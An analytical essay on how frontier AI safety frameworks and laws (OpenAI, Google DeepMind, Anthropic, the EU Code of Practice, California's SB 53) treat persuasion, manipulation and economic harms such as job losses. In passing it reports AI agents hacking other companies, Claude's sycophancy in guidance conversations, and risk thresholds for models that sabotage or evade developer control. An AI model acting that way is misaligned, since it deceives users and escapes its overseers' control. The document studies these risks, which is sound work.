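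OpenAI wrote that many of the challenges of AI persuasion "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". It cited its work on an industry standard for recording where media comes from and its support for state legislation on the same subject. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the measures that would replace tracking: the Model Spec (the company's published rules for how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including covert influence operations.

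Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI would stop assessing models before release for their power to persuade or manipulate people, and would instead watch for users who broke its rules afterwards. This monitoring might well catch a customer who runs a propaganda campaign, but it is less suited to detecting that a model has become unusually persuasive in ordinary conversations, where nobody is breaking a rule.

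OpenAI's argument has some merit. Labels showing a video's origin are of little use unless publishers and social media platforms adopt them, and no lab can arrange that alone. But the risks that OpenAI kept in its framework also need solutions from society, and OpenAI tests for them before release anyway. Its own plans for Critical biological capabilities include contributing to public policy and pandemic preparedness, and it promises to help improve policies on cyberdefence.

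OpenAI added that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" but did not specify which criterion they failed. It may have meant severity, since it referred to its definition of severe harm. That definition measures harm in deaths, injuries and dollars, and a stolen election could cause few deaths or injuries and little financial loss.

### A test case: $240 billion in lost pay

The following case is invented, and the verdicts are not OpenAI's. Suppose AI agents take over much of the work in bookkeeping, customer service and similar occupations, and two million workers each lose $60,000 a year for two years. The loss is $120 billion a year, or $240 billion over the two years.

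This is plausible in OpenAI's sense. Firms buy the agents and reduce their staff, and the workers who lose their jobs fail to find others that pay as well. The criterion requires only that such a path exists, not that it is likely.

The measurement requirement is harder to meet. A lab can test whether a model keeps accounts as well as a bookkeeper, but the size of the loss also depends on how many firms adopt the model, whether cheaper bookkeeping increases demand, and what other work is available. Biological tests have a similar weakness, since they measure what a model could teach a terrorist but not how many terrorists there are. OpenAI accepts them because it believes expertise is one of the main obstacles to an attack. An economist would have to argue similarly that skill at bookkeeping tasks is what protects bookkeepers' pay. The requirement might be met, but only after a good deal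 of research.

Whether the loss is severe depends on what counts as "economic damage", which OpenAI does not define. If lost pay counts, $240 billion is just about in the hundreds of billions. But the bookkeeping still gets done, and the employers have saved the same $240 billion, less what they paid for the agents, and may have passed some of it on to customers. An economist who added up everyone's gains and losses might find little damage, or even a net benefit, apart from what the workers could have produced while unemployed.

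That way of counting would also treat hackers' theft of $240 billion from bank accounts as a transfer from one group of people to another, yet surely everyone would call it economic damage. A defender of the narrower definition could reply that theft violates the owners' rights, whereas losing a job to a cheaper competitor normally doesn't. This distinction is reasonable, but it is moral and legal, and a testing team has no special expertise in such questions.

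The total also depends on assumptions. If the workers quickly found jobs at half their old pay, they would lose $120 billion, which most readers would probably not call "hundreds of billions". OpenAI does not specify a period for measuring the damage, so a smaller annual loss could qualify if added up over enough years.

The "net new" criterion takes into account an outcome's scale, its cost and who brings it about. Although recessions have put more than two million people out of work without AI, the case meets the criterion on that reading, because in 2021 no employer could buy software that did most of a bookkeeper's job for a small fraction of the salary.

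"Instantaneous or irremediable" is the hardest criterion for this case to meet. The loss grows with each missed pay cheque over two years, so it is not instantaneous. It is not irremediable either, because a government could pay unemployment benefits, fund retraining or compensate the workers. Some effects would be beyond repair, such as a career that never recovered or a marriage that broke up under the strain, but compensation can replace most of the lost income.

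Under this criterion, a harm counts as remediable if a remedy is feasible, whether or not anyone provides it. The two million workers' loss would still count as remediable if they received nothing. A cyberattack that caused $240 billion of damage in an afternoon would easily meet the criterion. In effect, the rule makes the lab responsible for sudden or permanent harms and leaves gradual, compensable ones to governments, regardless of whether governments have the money or the will to deal with them.

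Under a more extreme forecast, in which workers lose their bargaining power for good, as David Duvenaud warned the Canadian parliament, the harm might well be irremediable. But irreversible job loss is the hardest kind to demonstrate in advance, and no test of a model comes close to measuring that possibility. The job loss that is easiest to demonstrate is also the easiest to compensate.

### A filter that other companies share

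OpenAI credits Meta's framework as an influence on its criteria, and the largest developers describe their priorities in similar terms. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes how these companies choose risks and lists four features that make a risk suitable for a safety framework.

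| Frontier Model Forum | Meaning | Nearest criterion at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Heightened marginal risk | AI adds to the danger from existing tools | Net new |
| Severity and scale | Severe harm to many people, or tens of billions of dollars of economic damage | Severe |
| Credibility | A credible path to extreme harm, even if unlikely | Plausible |
| Velocity and irreversibility | Harm could be instantaneous or potentially irreversible | Instantaneous or irremediable |

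The Forum does not separately require a risk to be measurable, and its financial threshold is about ten times lower. The two million workers' losses would comfortably exceed that threshold, even if they were halved. The case would still have difficulty with the last feature, which the Forum explains by saying that these risks typically lack adequate warning signs, so developers may not have time to react. A two-year decline in pay gives plenty of warning to anyone tracking pay.

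The Forum's list describes common practice but does not bind its members, who can reach different conclusions from similar reasoning. Google DeepMind, for example, still covers manipulation despite regarding it as a slower threat. OpenAI could have kept persuasion too, perhaps with lighter requirements.

### The case for a short list

OpenAI defends its high bar by arguing that the most severe risks should get attention in proportion to their size, while other safety work covers less severe ones. The framework can stop a launch, which is a drastic step. If it covered every serious complaint about AI, the advisory group would have to spend much of its time on matters it understood poorly, and leadership might get used to overriding the group.

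The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar argument by comparison with older industries. Nuclear energy, finance and national security all separate manageable risks from those that need exceptional precautions, and many AI developers have broader policies for the manageable ones. The Forum also observes that countries generally agree about the dangers that safety frameworks cover, while culture may shape how people see other AI risks. Nearly everyone wants to prevent a biological attack, but people disagree about how much disruption to employment is acceptable in exchange for cheaper services. A private company has no obvious right to settle that question for them. The Forum concludes that decisions about acceptable risk need "inclusive public discourse".

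A safety researcher at another organisation, who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn, thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through terms of service. The researcher considered persuasion hard to evaluate before release and less clearly defined than the risk of a chemical or cyber attack.

These are good reasons to keep most social harms from automatically blocking a release, but weaker reasons for not testing at all. A lab could measure persuasion before launch and publish the result without basing the release decision on it. The defence also depends on the other policies existing. OpenAI could name several for persuasion, but its framework offers no equivalent for effects on jobs.

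### What the critics objected to

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz strongly opposes the removal of persuasion, which he had praised OpenAI for including when similar frameworks left it out. He accepts that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but argues that no such response could cope with a model at OpenAI's old Critical level, which could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interest.

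The only technical ground Mowshowitz could find for excluding persuasion was the criterion that a harm be "instantaneous or irremediable". Mowshowitz concedes that there is good reason to leave out harms that people can deal with after they start. But persuasion may leave the people who would have to respond unable to do so, because a sufficiently persuasive model could convince them that nothing was wrong and that it was not especially persuasive.

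This is a serious objection to excluding extreme persuasion, though it rests on a capability that OpenAI had defined but not observed. Election manipulation is a more ordinary example that supports much of the same point. Voters who learn in December that a campaign manipulated them in November usually can't hold the election again. If OpenAI had dropped persuasion only because the harm is reversible, elections would be an obvious exception.

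Mowshowitz also regretted that OpenAI had dropped the search for unknown unknowns. Under version 2, OpenAI reviews its categories periodically and when it learns significant new information. In Mowshowitz's view, this means OpenAI revises the framework once a danger is known, whereas the old provision was meant to allow for dangers before anyone could identify them. The same problem applies to diffuse harms, which people tend to recognise late.

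According to Goldman and Kahn, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected instead that version 2 no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, and wrote that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". The first version had required tests on models that OpenAI had fine-tuned, or trained further, for a particular kind of misuse, to find out how dangerous they could become in the wrong hands. Version 2 still mentions fine-tuning as a test method, for example if OpenAI plans to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. Adler was nonetheless happy overall that OpenAI had updated the framework, which it was not strictly obliged to do.

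Adler's point concerns who can hold OpenAI to its rules, although it is not about persuasion. OpenAI wrote the framework and can shorten it with its own leadership's approval. The company published a list of changes with version 2, but Mowshowitz warned readers not to rely on the list because it was incomplete. OpenAI announced the removal of persuasion, but people like Adler had to find less prominent changes by comparing the two texts.

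### How twelve frameworks handle unknown risks

OpenAI is not unusual in lacking a strong process for finding new kinds of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), written for the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%.

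Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. Their frameworks focus on risk categories chosen in advance, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and lack a process for detecting emerging threats.

All twelve scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, the largest risk they are willing to accept, stated as both the severity and likelihood of harm. Many use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. OpenAI quantifies severity but gives no maximum probability, so outsiders can't tell whether it would accept a 1% chance of severe harm or only one in a million. If labs haven't defined their risk tolerance for biological weapons, it is not surprising that they haven't defined it for unemployment.

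The low totals partly reflect a demanding standard. Stelling and colleagues compared young AI companies with industries that have had decades to develop their methods, and some of the SaferAI team had helped write the benchmark. The scoring required judgment and covered written commitments, which may differ from what companies do. Still, a framework combining the best practices found across the twelve companies would have scored 54%, so the median company could improve a great deal just by copying its competitors.

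### The promised update

OpenAI wrote in version 2 of the framework that it expected to update it before any of its models reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, placed Astra at that level for cybersecurity but still linked to the April 2025 announcement of version 2. OpenAI does not seem to have published a version 3 since.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, though OpenAI promised only to "evolve" it in its own post that day. The post covers monitoring, alignment and security during training and deployment, and does not mention persuasion or economic harm.

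OpenAI brought manipulation back as a risk category because of EU rules, in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, a legal compliance document separate from the Preparedness Framework. At its launch, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

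## What the law makes developers assess

The European Union and California now both require frontier labs to assess certain risks. A lab can't drop these legal duties the way OpenAI can shorten its own Preparedness Framework. The EU's rules cover manipulation and could also extend to economic harm, while California's law covers only disasters that arise from a single incident.

### Systemic risk in the EU's AI Act

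The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Such a risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their actual or reasonably foreseeable effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale through the value chain, which includes the businesses that build products on a model.

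This definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of money, and the harm need not be sudden. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers practical steps. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired working groups behind its chapter on safety and security. The Code is voluntary, but companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the Act, as the legal paper *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains. Companies that don't follow it can try to show compliance in another way.

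### Four compulsory risks and a longer list

Companies that sign the Code must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

Each signatory also lists other risks that its model might pose. The Code's examples include major accidents, concentration of power, and risks to public mental health, privacy, the environment, democratic processes and "economic security".

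Neither the four compulsory risks nor the examples mention employment, wages or unemployment. Economic security comes closest, but the list does not define the term. It could mean a household's ability to earn a living or a country's ability to protect its industries and supplies, and governments often use it in the second sense. A risk to "society as a whole" could include mass unemployment. So a lab may include labour displacement in its own list of risks, but the text does not clearly require it to.

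The lab then decides which of the listed risks are systemic, using the three parts of the Act's definition. If AI agents gradually took over the work of two million office workers, the effect on the market would be significant, and it would spread as thousands of businesses adopted the agents. It is harder to show that the risk is specific to the most advanced models, because older and cheaper ones can do some office work too.

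*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) criticises this part of the definition because it could exclude many harms that less capable models also cause. The paper proposes a looser reading, under which a risk counts if the most advanced models increase it significantly. Large-scale discrimination could then qualify. Job losses could too, if a new model did much more of a bookkeeper's work than its predecessors, which an economist could test.

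The Code also names six characteristics that contribute to a risk being systemic, including speed and difficulty of reversal. It requires neither of these, so gradual job loss is not excluded for being slow or because governments can compensate for much of it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, by contrast, tracks a harm only if it is instantaneous or irremediable. The EU's rules therefore cover diffuse harms more readily than OpenAI's policy does.

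### If a lab listed job losses

A lab that identified job losses as a systemic risk would need to write scenarios, gather evidence, test the model, estimate the probability and severity of the harm, and monitor the model after release. The Code suggests market analyses, expert interviews and surveys of affected people as sources of evidence. The testing team would need knowledge of the subject, typically shown by a relevant PhD or three years of work in the field. Labour economists would therefore gain a formal role in assessing models before release, which the three largest labs do not appear to give them now.

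The lab would also have to decide how much risk is acceptable. For the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do. For other risks, it can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. It may release the model only if it judges each systemic risk, and the overall risk, to be acceptable.

In effect, the company would have to write down how much unemployment it was prepared to cause. Few companies would do that voluntarily, and they can avoid it by concluding that job losses are not a systemic risk. They must still send a report describing how they identified risks to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Officials could then ask why a company had left out job losses.

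### California's "single incident"

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, is narrower. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk", follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise "from a single incident" in which the model does one of three things:

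- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The words "single incident" limit which losses a developer can add together. If a cyberattack destroys property worth $1.1 billion in one afternoon, the losses have a common cause and exceed the $1 billion threshold. But if 100,000 firms each cut $50,000 from their payrolls because of the same model, workers lose $5 billion through separate decisions that managers make on different dates, none of them close to $1 billion. However many firms did this, there would be no single incident to report, so even the $240 billion loss of pay in the earlier example would fall outside the law.

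Removing those two words would not make SB 53 cover job losses. Suppose a bank replaces 20,000 employees on the same day, each earning $60,000. Together they lose $1.2 billion in pay over the following year, and the announcement could reasonably count as one incident. But SB 53 counts damage to property, and salary that nobody has yet earned is hard to describe as property. The decision was also made by the bank's managers, and the model did none of the three things on the list.

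Under this narrow definition, a developer can work out in advance what to test for, and a court can usually establish whether an attack took place. This matters because the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the developer's own framework.

SB 53 also limits its whistleblower protections to employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. An economist who studies hiring would normally have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Every year, a state department must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but the law does not require it to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

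Another part of SB 53 would give labour organisations three of the 14 seats on a body planning a public computing cluster, if the state funds it.

### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it complies with both the EU's and California's rules. The framework's definition of systemic risk includes California's threshold of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses. OpenAI gives this as an example of severe harm, so other harms could count too. But the EU's definition has no such threshold, and a company that designs one process for two laws may apply the narrower definition to both. The framework covers the Code's four compulsory risks but none from the longer list.

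OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for three of the four areas. In cybersecurity, a model in the lowest tier gives help comparable to what public resources offer, while the highest tier closely resembles the Critical level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI sets no tiers for manipulation. It calls its approach "exploratory" because the subject is new, and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Newness can't fully explain the lack of tiers, since OpenAI published tiers for loss of control even though it describes most of those as exploratory too.

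Monitoring suits OpenAI's examples of manipulation, which are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. The Code's definition focuses more on the model's own ability to persuade, particularly in long exchanges where people can't reasonably detect the influence. Testers could measure that ability before release.

OpenAI's approach is also hard to reconcile with the Code, which requires measurable tiers for all four compulsory risks and an estimate of how likely and severe each one is. OpenAI writes that it currently makes these estimates for the three risks other than manipulation. The published document only summarizes the framework that OpenAI maintains under the Code. The unredacted version, which signatories must give the AI Office, may include tiers for manipulation. If it doesn't, OpenAI appears to fall short of the Code's requirement.

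The framework also specifies who may propose changes to it, including executives, the Safety Advisory Group, and the heads of safety, security, compliance and legal work, but not the chief economist. An economist who wanted to add labour displacement would need to persuade one of the people listed to propose it.

### Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation

Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts, and if this could reasonably lead to additional harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and gives no figure for a "substantial" change.

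As of late September, the newest version of the framework was the one from April 2026, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). That version introduced lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. These apply to weapons and to models that might evade human oversight, but not to manipulation. A model that misled many people without causing severe harm could therefore stay below the only threshold for manipulation.

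Google DeepMind added the manipulation threshold in September 2025. A representative at the time described a new set of tests for the capability (Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) later published the method of a study with human participants. Researchers record each participant's attitudes and randomly assign participants to three groups. One group does not use AI, and the other two talk to a model that tries to steer them. The model's instructions are more explicit for one of these two groups. The researchers then measure attitudes again and look for changes in behaviour.

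*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) applied this kind of test to public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. The results varied by subject and country, so a reassuring result for health advice in the UK may not hold for financial advice in India. How often a model tried to manipulate people did not reliably predict how much it affected them. Testers who only counted manipulative phrases in a model's answers could therefore misjudge the danger.

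These findings make testing more expensive, but they weaken the case for relying on monitoring alone. A lab can measure at least some of a model's manipulative power before release, and the study recommends its method for that purpose. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about 15 pages on manipulation, more than it has on weapons or on cyberattacks, and covers testing by independent outsiders.

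| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Lists harmful manipulation | Yes | Yes |
| Published threshold | None | One, exploratory |
| Main approach | Monitoring after release | Testing against the threshold before the first outside release |
| Reason for caution | The field is new, and monitoring may work better than tests | The field is new, the harm is slower, and society can defend itself |

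### Does listing a risk change what labs do?

The two companies list the same risk but handle it very differently. OpenAI still prefers monitoring, much as it did in 2025, when it stopped tracking persuasion. Judging by the published documents, the EU's rules led OpenAI to include manipulation in its documentation again but did not restore a threshold that could delay a release.

Google DeepMind seems a better example of a rule changing a lab's behaviour, because it added its threshold two months after the Code appeared in July 2025. But a representative told Axios that the company would "continue to track" the capability, which suggests that its interest predated the Code. The Code may have sped up existing work, or had little to do with it.

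Listing a risk in the Code still makes it harder for developers to stop assessing it. A signatory that stopped assessing manipulation would break the Code and have to show the AI Office that it complied with the Act in some other way. The list also gives officials a standard they can use to ask OpenAI for its manipulation tiers, but they have no comparable basis for demanding a forecast of job losses.

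### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% would be €600 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

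In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But the Commission has few people for the technical work, with 36 staff in its evaluation unit shortly before the powers took effect (Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Developers also have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*).

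In October 2026, in the first test of the new powers, the AI Office was reportedly investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked other companies. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) adds that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Hacking is one of the risks developers must assess, and its victims are easy to identify. If officials struggle to apply the Act even here, they are unlikely to apply it soon to a harm as gradual and disputed as falling graduate recruitment.

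### The case for leaving jobs to labour and tax law

There is a good argument that rules for AI models are the wrong way to deal with unemployment. Employers decide whether to cut jobs, and labour law can require them to give notice, consult staff and pay compensation, whichever model they use. Taxes can fund unemployment benefits and change the cost of employing people relative to buying software. A regulator who blocked one model would achieve little if employers could buy another.

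An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues more generally that developers often lack the expertise and legitimacy to manage harms that depend on how people use AI. It recommends that organisations assess the risks of their own uses of AI, and that governments bring in outsiders with relevant knowledge. The essay compares AI to the flooding after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. The broken levee led to a new $14.5 billion flood-control system, but weak public services and crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths.

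The comparison works well for employment. The same model could cause severe hardship in a country with little unemployment insurance and much less in one with generous benefits and good retraining, and a lab has no control over those policies.

But a labour ministry needs warning to prepare for job losses, and a lab knows what its next model can do before anyone else. The lab could share that information without deciding how much unemployment is acceptable. The Code makes this difficult because a lab that identifies a systemic risk must judge it acceptable before going ahead with release. For employment, lawmakers could separate assessment from release by requiring labs to report likely effects to labour authorities, without giving those authorities the power to delay the model. Neither the Code nor SB 53 contains such a duty.

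## Anthropic: a release policy for catastrophes and a separate institute for society

Anthropic already collects some of the information that a labour authority would want from a lab. Its economists publish data on the tasks people give its model, Claude. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made some of the industry's most alarming forecasts about jobs. But the company keeps this research separate from its rules for releasing models.

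Anthropic's safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July and focuses on catastrophic risks. In one sentence of the introduction, Anthropic writes that these "are not the only risks we consider important" and that its Usage Policy and research on societal impacts address other concerns.

The Usage Policy sets out what customers may do with Claude. Anthropic can enforce it against fraudsters by closing their accounts. But a firm that needs five bookkeepers instead of ten because of Claude has broken no rule, and Anthropic probably wants customers like it. That leaves job losses to the researchers, who can measure them but have no formal power to hold back a model.

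### What counts as catastrophic

Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the gravest harm that advanced AI might do, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It uses the term in its plain meaning, not as any law defines it, so the harm need not arise from a single incident, whereas under California's SB 53 it must. Unemployment of 20% in several large economies at once might bring down banks and governments, and many people would call that destabilising.

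In practice, though, Anthropic built the policy around four thresholds, and none of them concerns jobs, wages or elections.

| Threshold | What Anthropic plans to do itself | What it recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| AI significantly helps people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its current filters, access controls and security | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
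| AI replaces the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on the likeliest threats | The same argument for well-funded teams, which would probably require much stronger security |
| AI with access to sensitive systems could commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Report on its models' abilities and tendencies, and on how it monitors them | A strong argument that the AI will not carry out such sabotage |
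| AI automates or dramatically speeds up research in key fields | Pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse its AI development, and submit its risk reports to outside review | A strong argument that covers even hostile states and the developer's own staff |

The threshold for automated research comes closest to addressing a social effect. Anthropic fears that very fast progress in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI could disrupt the global balance of power. For now, the company tests only for the automation of AI research. A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five.

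AI progress doubling in speed, plausibly because of automation, would also meet the threshold. One year would then bring as much progress as two years would have brought before. For example, if computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each tripled every year, their combined effect would grow ninefold a year. At double the speed, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

One of Anthropic's four thresholds for catastrophic risk is crossed if AI can do the jobs of a particular group of the company's own workers. The danger Anthropic has in mind is runaway progress, not lost pay, but its economists study the same change as a matter of employment. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August 2026 interactive AI agents were working six times as many hours as employees, and that junior positions had become a smaller share of the company's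 technical hiring. These figures could help Anthropic judge how close it is to the threshold, whereas the same figures for an accounting firm would have no bearing on any of the four.

Anthropic could still consider mass unemployment without rewriting the policy. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which must cover at least the listed threats and explain how the company chose them, so staff could add others. Each report also explains whether the models' benefits justify their risks. Faster economic growth could presumably count as a benefit, while job losses short of a catastrophe would not count as a risk, even though the same automation can cause both.

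### What Anthropic will do alone

The table's division between company plans and industry recommendations began with version 3.0 in February 2026. Anthropic's earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic now argues that the total risk depends on every developer. It says that if it paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace of development and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

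The company still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated research. It also promises to delay if all competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk and Anthropic has not yet matched them. It may pause in other cases, but has not committed to doing so.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund worry that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. However, they note that the old policy had an escape clause for when competitors took fewer precautions, and they doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused. On balance, they would rather a company be honest about its limits than retain a commitment it won't follow. They also object that Anthropic sets its own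 goals and judges its own progress. Anthropic has since given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports.

Amodei and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on each Risk Report and on any release plans that depend on it. If they justify going ahead largely by comparing the risks with those from other companies' models, the board and the Trust must also approve the report. Amodei and the officer propose changes to the policy, so an economist who wanted it to include a threshold for unemployment would need to convince one of them and then the board.

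### The Anthropic Institute

Anthropic launched the Anthropic Institute in March 2026 under Jack Clark, combining three existing teams. Societal Impacts studies how people use AI, Economic Research tracks its effects on jobs and the wider economy, and the Frontier Red Team tests the limits of what models can do. Anthropic did not give staff numbers at the launch, but it planned to expand all three teams and start new ones, including teams to work on forecasting AI progress and on the legal system.

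Economists therefore work in the same organisation as the people who test for dangerous capabilities. The Red Team works on subjects such as biosecurity, which the release policy covers, so its results are clearly useful for a Risk Report. The other two teams mostly study effects that the policy does not cover.

The institute's founding questions include how powerful AI will change jobs and economies, which threats it will magnify, how society should help companies choose the values of AI systems, and who should be told if AI begins to improve itself. Anthropic also said the institute would talk to workers and industries facing displacement.

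Anthropic announced three hires. Matt Botvinick, a former research director at Google DeepMind, leads work on AI and the rule of law. Anton Korinek, an economist on leave from the University of Virginia, studies how AI could transform economic activity. Zoë Hitzig, who had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI, joined "to connect our economics work to model training and development".

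Hitzig's job is the most relevant to the split between builders and impact researchers, because someone is now responsible for taking findings from one group to the other. Anthropic did not explain what the connection would involve or whether it would extend to release decisions. On its page, *Economics*, Anthropic's economics team describes its audience as policymakers and the public.

Korinek's modelling is an example of work for that audience. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* lets readers enter their own expectations about AI and see what they imply for the US economy in 2030. If AI raises growth to at most about twice its normal rate, unemployment stays within its historical range. If growth exceeds anything in economic history, society becomes far richer, but wages and job prospects for knowledge workers suffer. A builder could use such a model to explore how the next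 version of Claude might affect employment, but Anthropic presents this one as a tool for the public.

### A finding that changed how Claude behaves

The Societal Impacts team has influenced at least two models. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, researchers sampled a million conversations from that spring. Limiting the sample to unique users left about 639,000 conversations, of which 38,000 were requests for personal guidance, such as whether to take a job or how to handle a partner.

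The researchers looked for sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising people too readily. It occurred in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. They concentrated on relationships, which had the largest number of sycophantic conversations. People argued with Claude more often about relationships than about other subjects, and Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when people argued with it (18% against 9%).

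The team then used what it had learned to train new models:

1. Researchers identified the ways people put pressure on Claude, such as criticising its first assessment or giving a flood of one-sided detail.
2. They created artificial conversations with the same patterns.
3. Claude wrote two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's published account of how it should behave.
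4. To test the new models, the researchers gave them the openings of real conversations in which older versions had been sycophantic. A model tends to stay consistent with what has gone before, so this made it harder to do better.

On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. The other new model, Claude Mythos Preview, also improved, and both did better on other subjects. Anthropic does not attribute the whole improvement to the new training data, because many things change between models and Anthropic had no version trained without the data for comparison. The graders were Claude models, which may misjudge some conversations.

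Still, this is good evidence that impact researchers at Anthropic can change what the builders make. The study mentions no launch that the company delayed or made conditional on the result, so it doesn't show that these researchers can change a release.

Sycophancy is also easier for a lab to address than most social harms, because it happens inside the conversation, where researchers can detect it and training can reduce it. The loss of entry-level jobs happens elsewhere and may result from Claude working as intended. It is hard to see how training could make a model displace fewer bookkeepers without also making it worse at their work.

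### How the Economic Index turns conversations into data on occupations

To study work, Anthropic's economists rely mainly on the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports and datasets on how people use Claude. They produce the figures in four steps:

1. **Sampling.** Software takes a small share of conversations every day. Earlier editions used samples from a single week.
2. **Labelling.** Claude answers a common set of questions about every conversation in the sample, as Anthropic explained when it introduced this method. According to Anthropic (2026), the transcripts are anonymised. The questions include whether the conversation was for work, study or personal use, how much Claude decided for itself, and whether it succeeded.
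3. **Matching.** The system assigns each work task to the occupation that typically performs it. Economists can then add official figures for that occupation, such as its median wage.
4. **Adding up.** Anthropic publishes totals, not individual conversations. Where an occupation has few people in the data, it may combine that occupation with similar ones to protect their privacy.

Suppose a restaurant owner asks Claude to write an advertisement for a new menu. Claude might label the conversation as work that produced marketing content, and the system might match it to the occupation of marketing manager. The published data would count the conversation in a total, without including its text or the owner's name.

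When a model reads the conversations, staff don't have to, but mistakes are harder to find. In the study of personal guidance, researchers could check the labels by hand only for a small number of conversations that users had agreed to share.

### What the June 2026 edition found

In the latest edition of the index, published in June, Anthropic (2026) found that 93% of conversations in the chat app and in Cowork, a product for longer tasks, produced an identifiable output. Explanations were the most common output (17%), followed by documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Personal use rose from about 35% of these conversations on weekdays to just under half at weekends.

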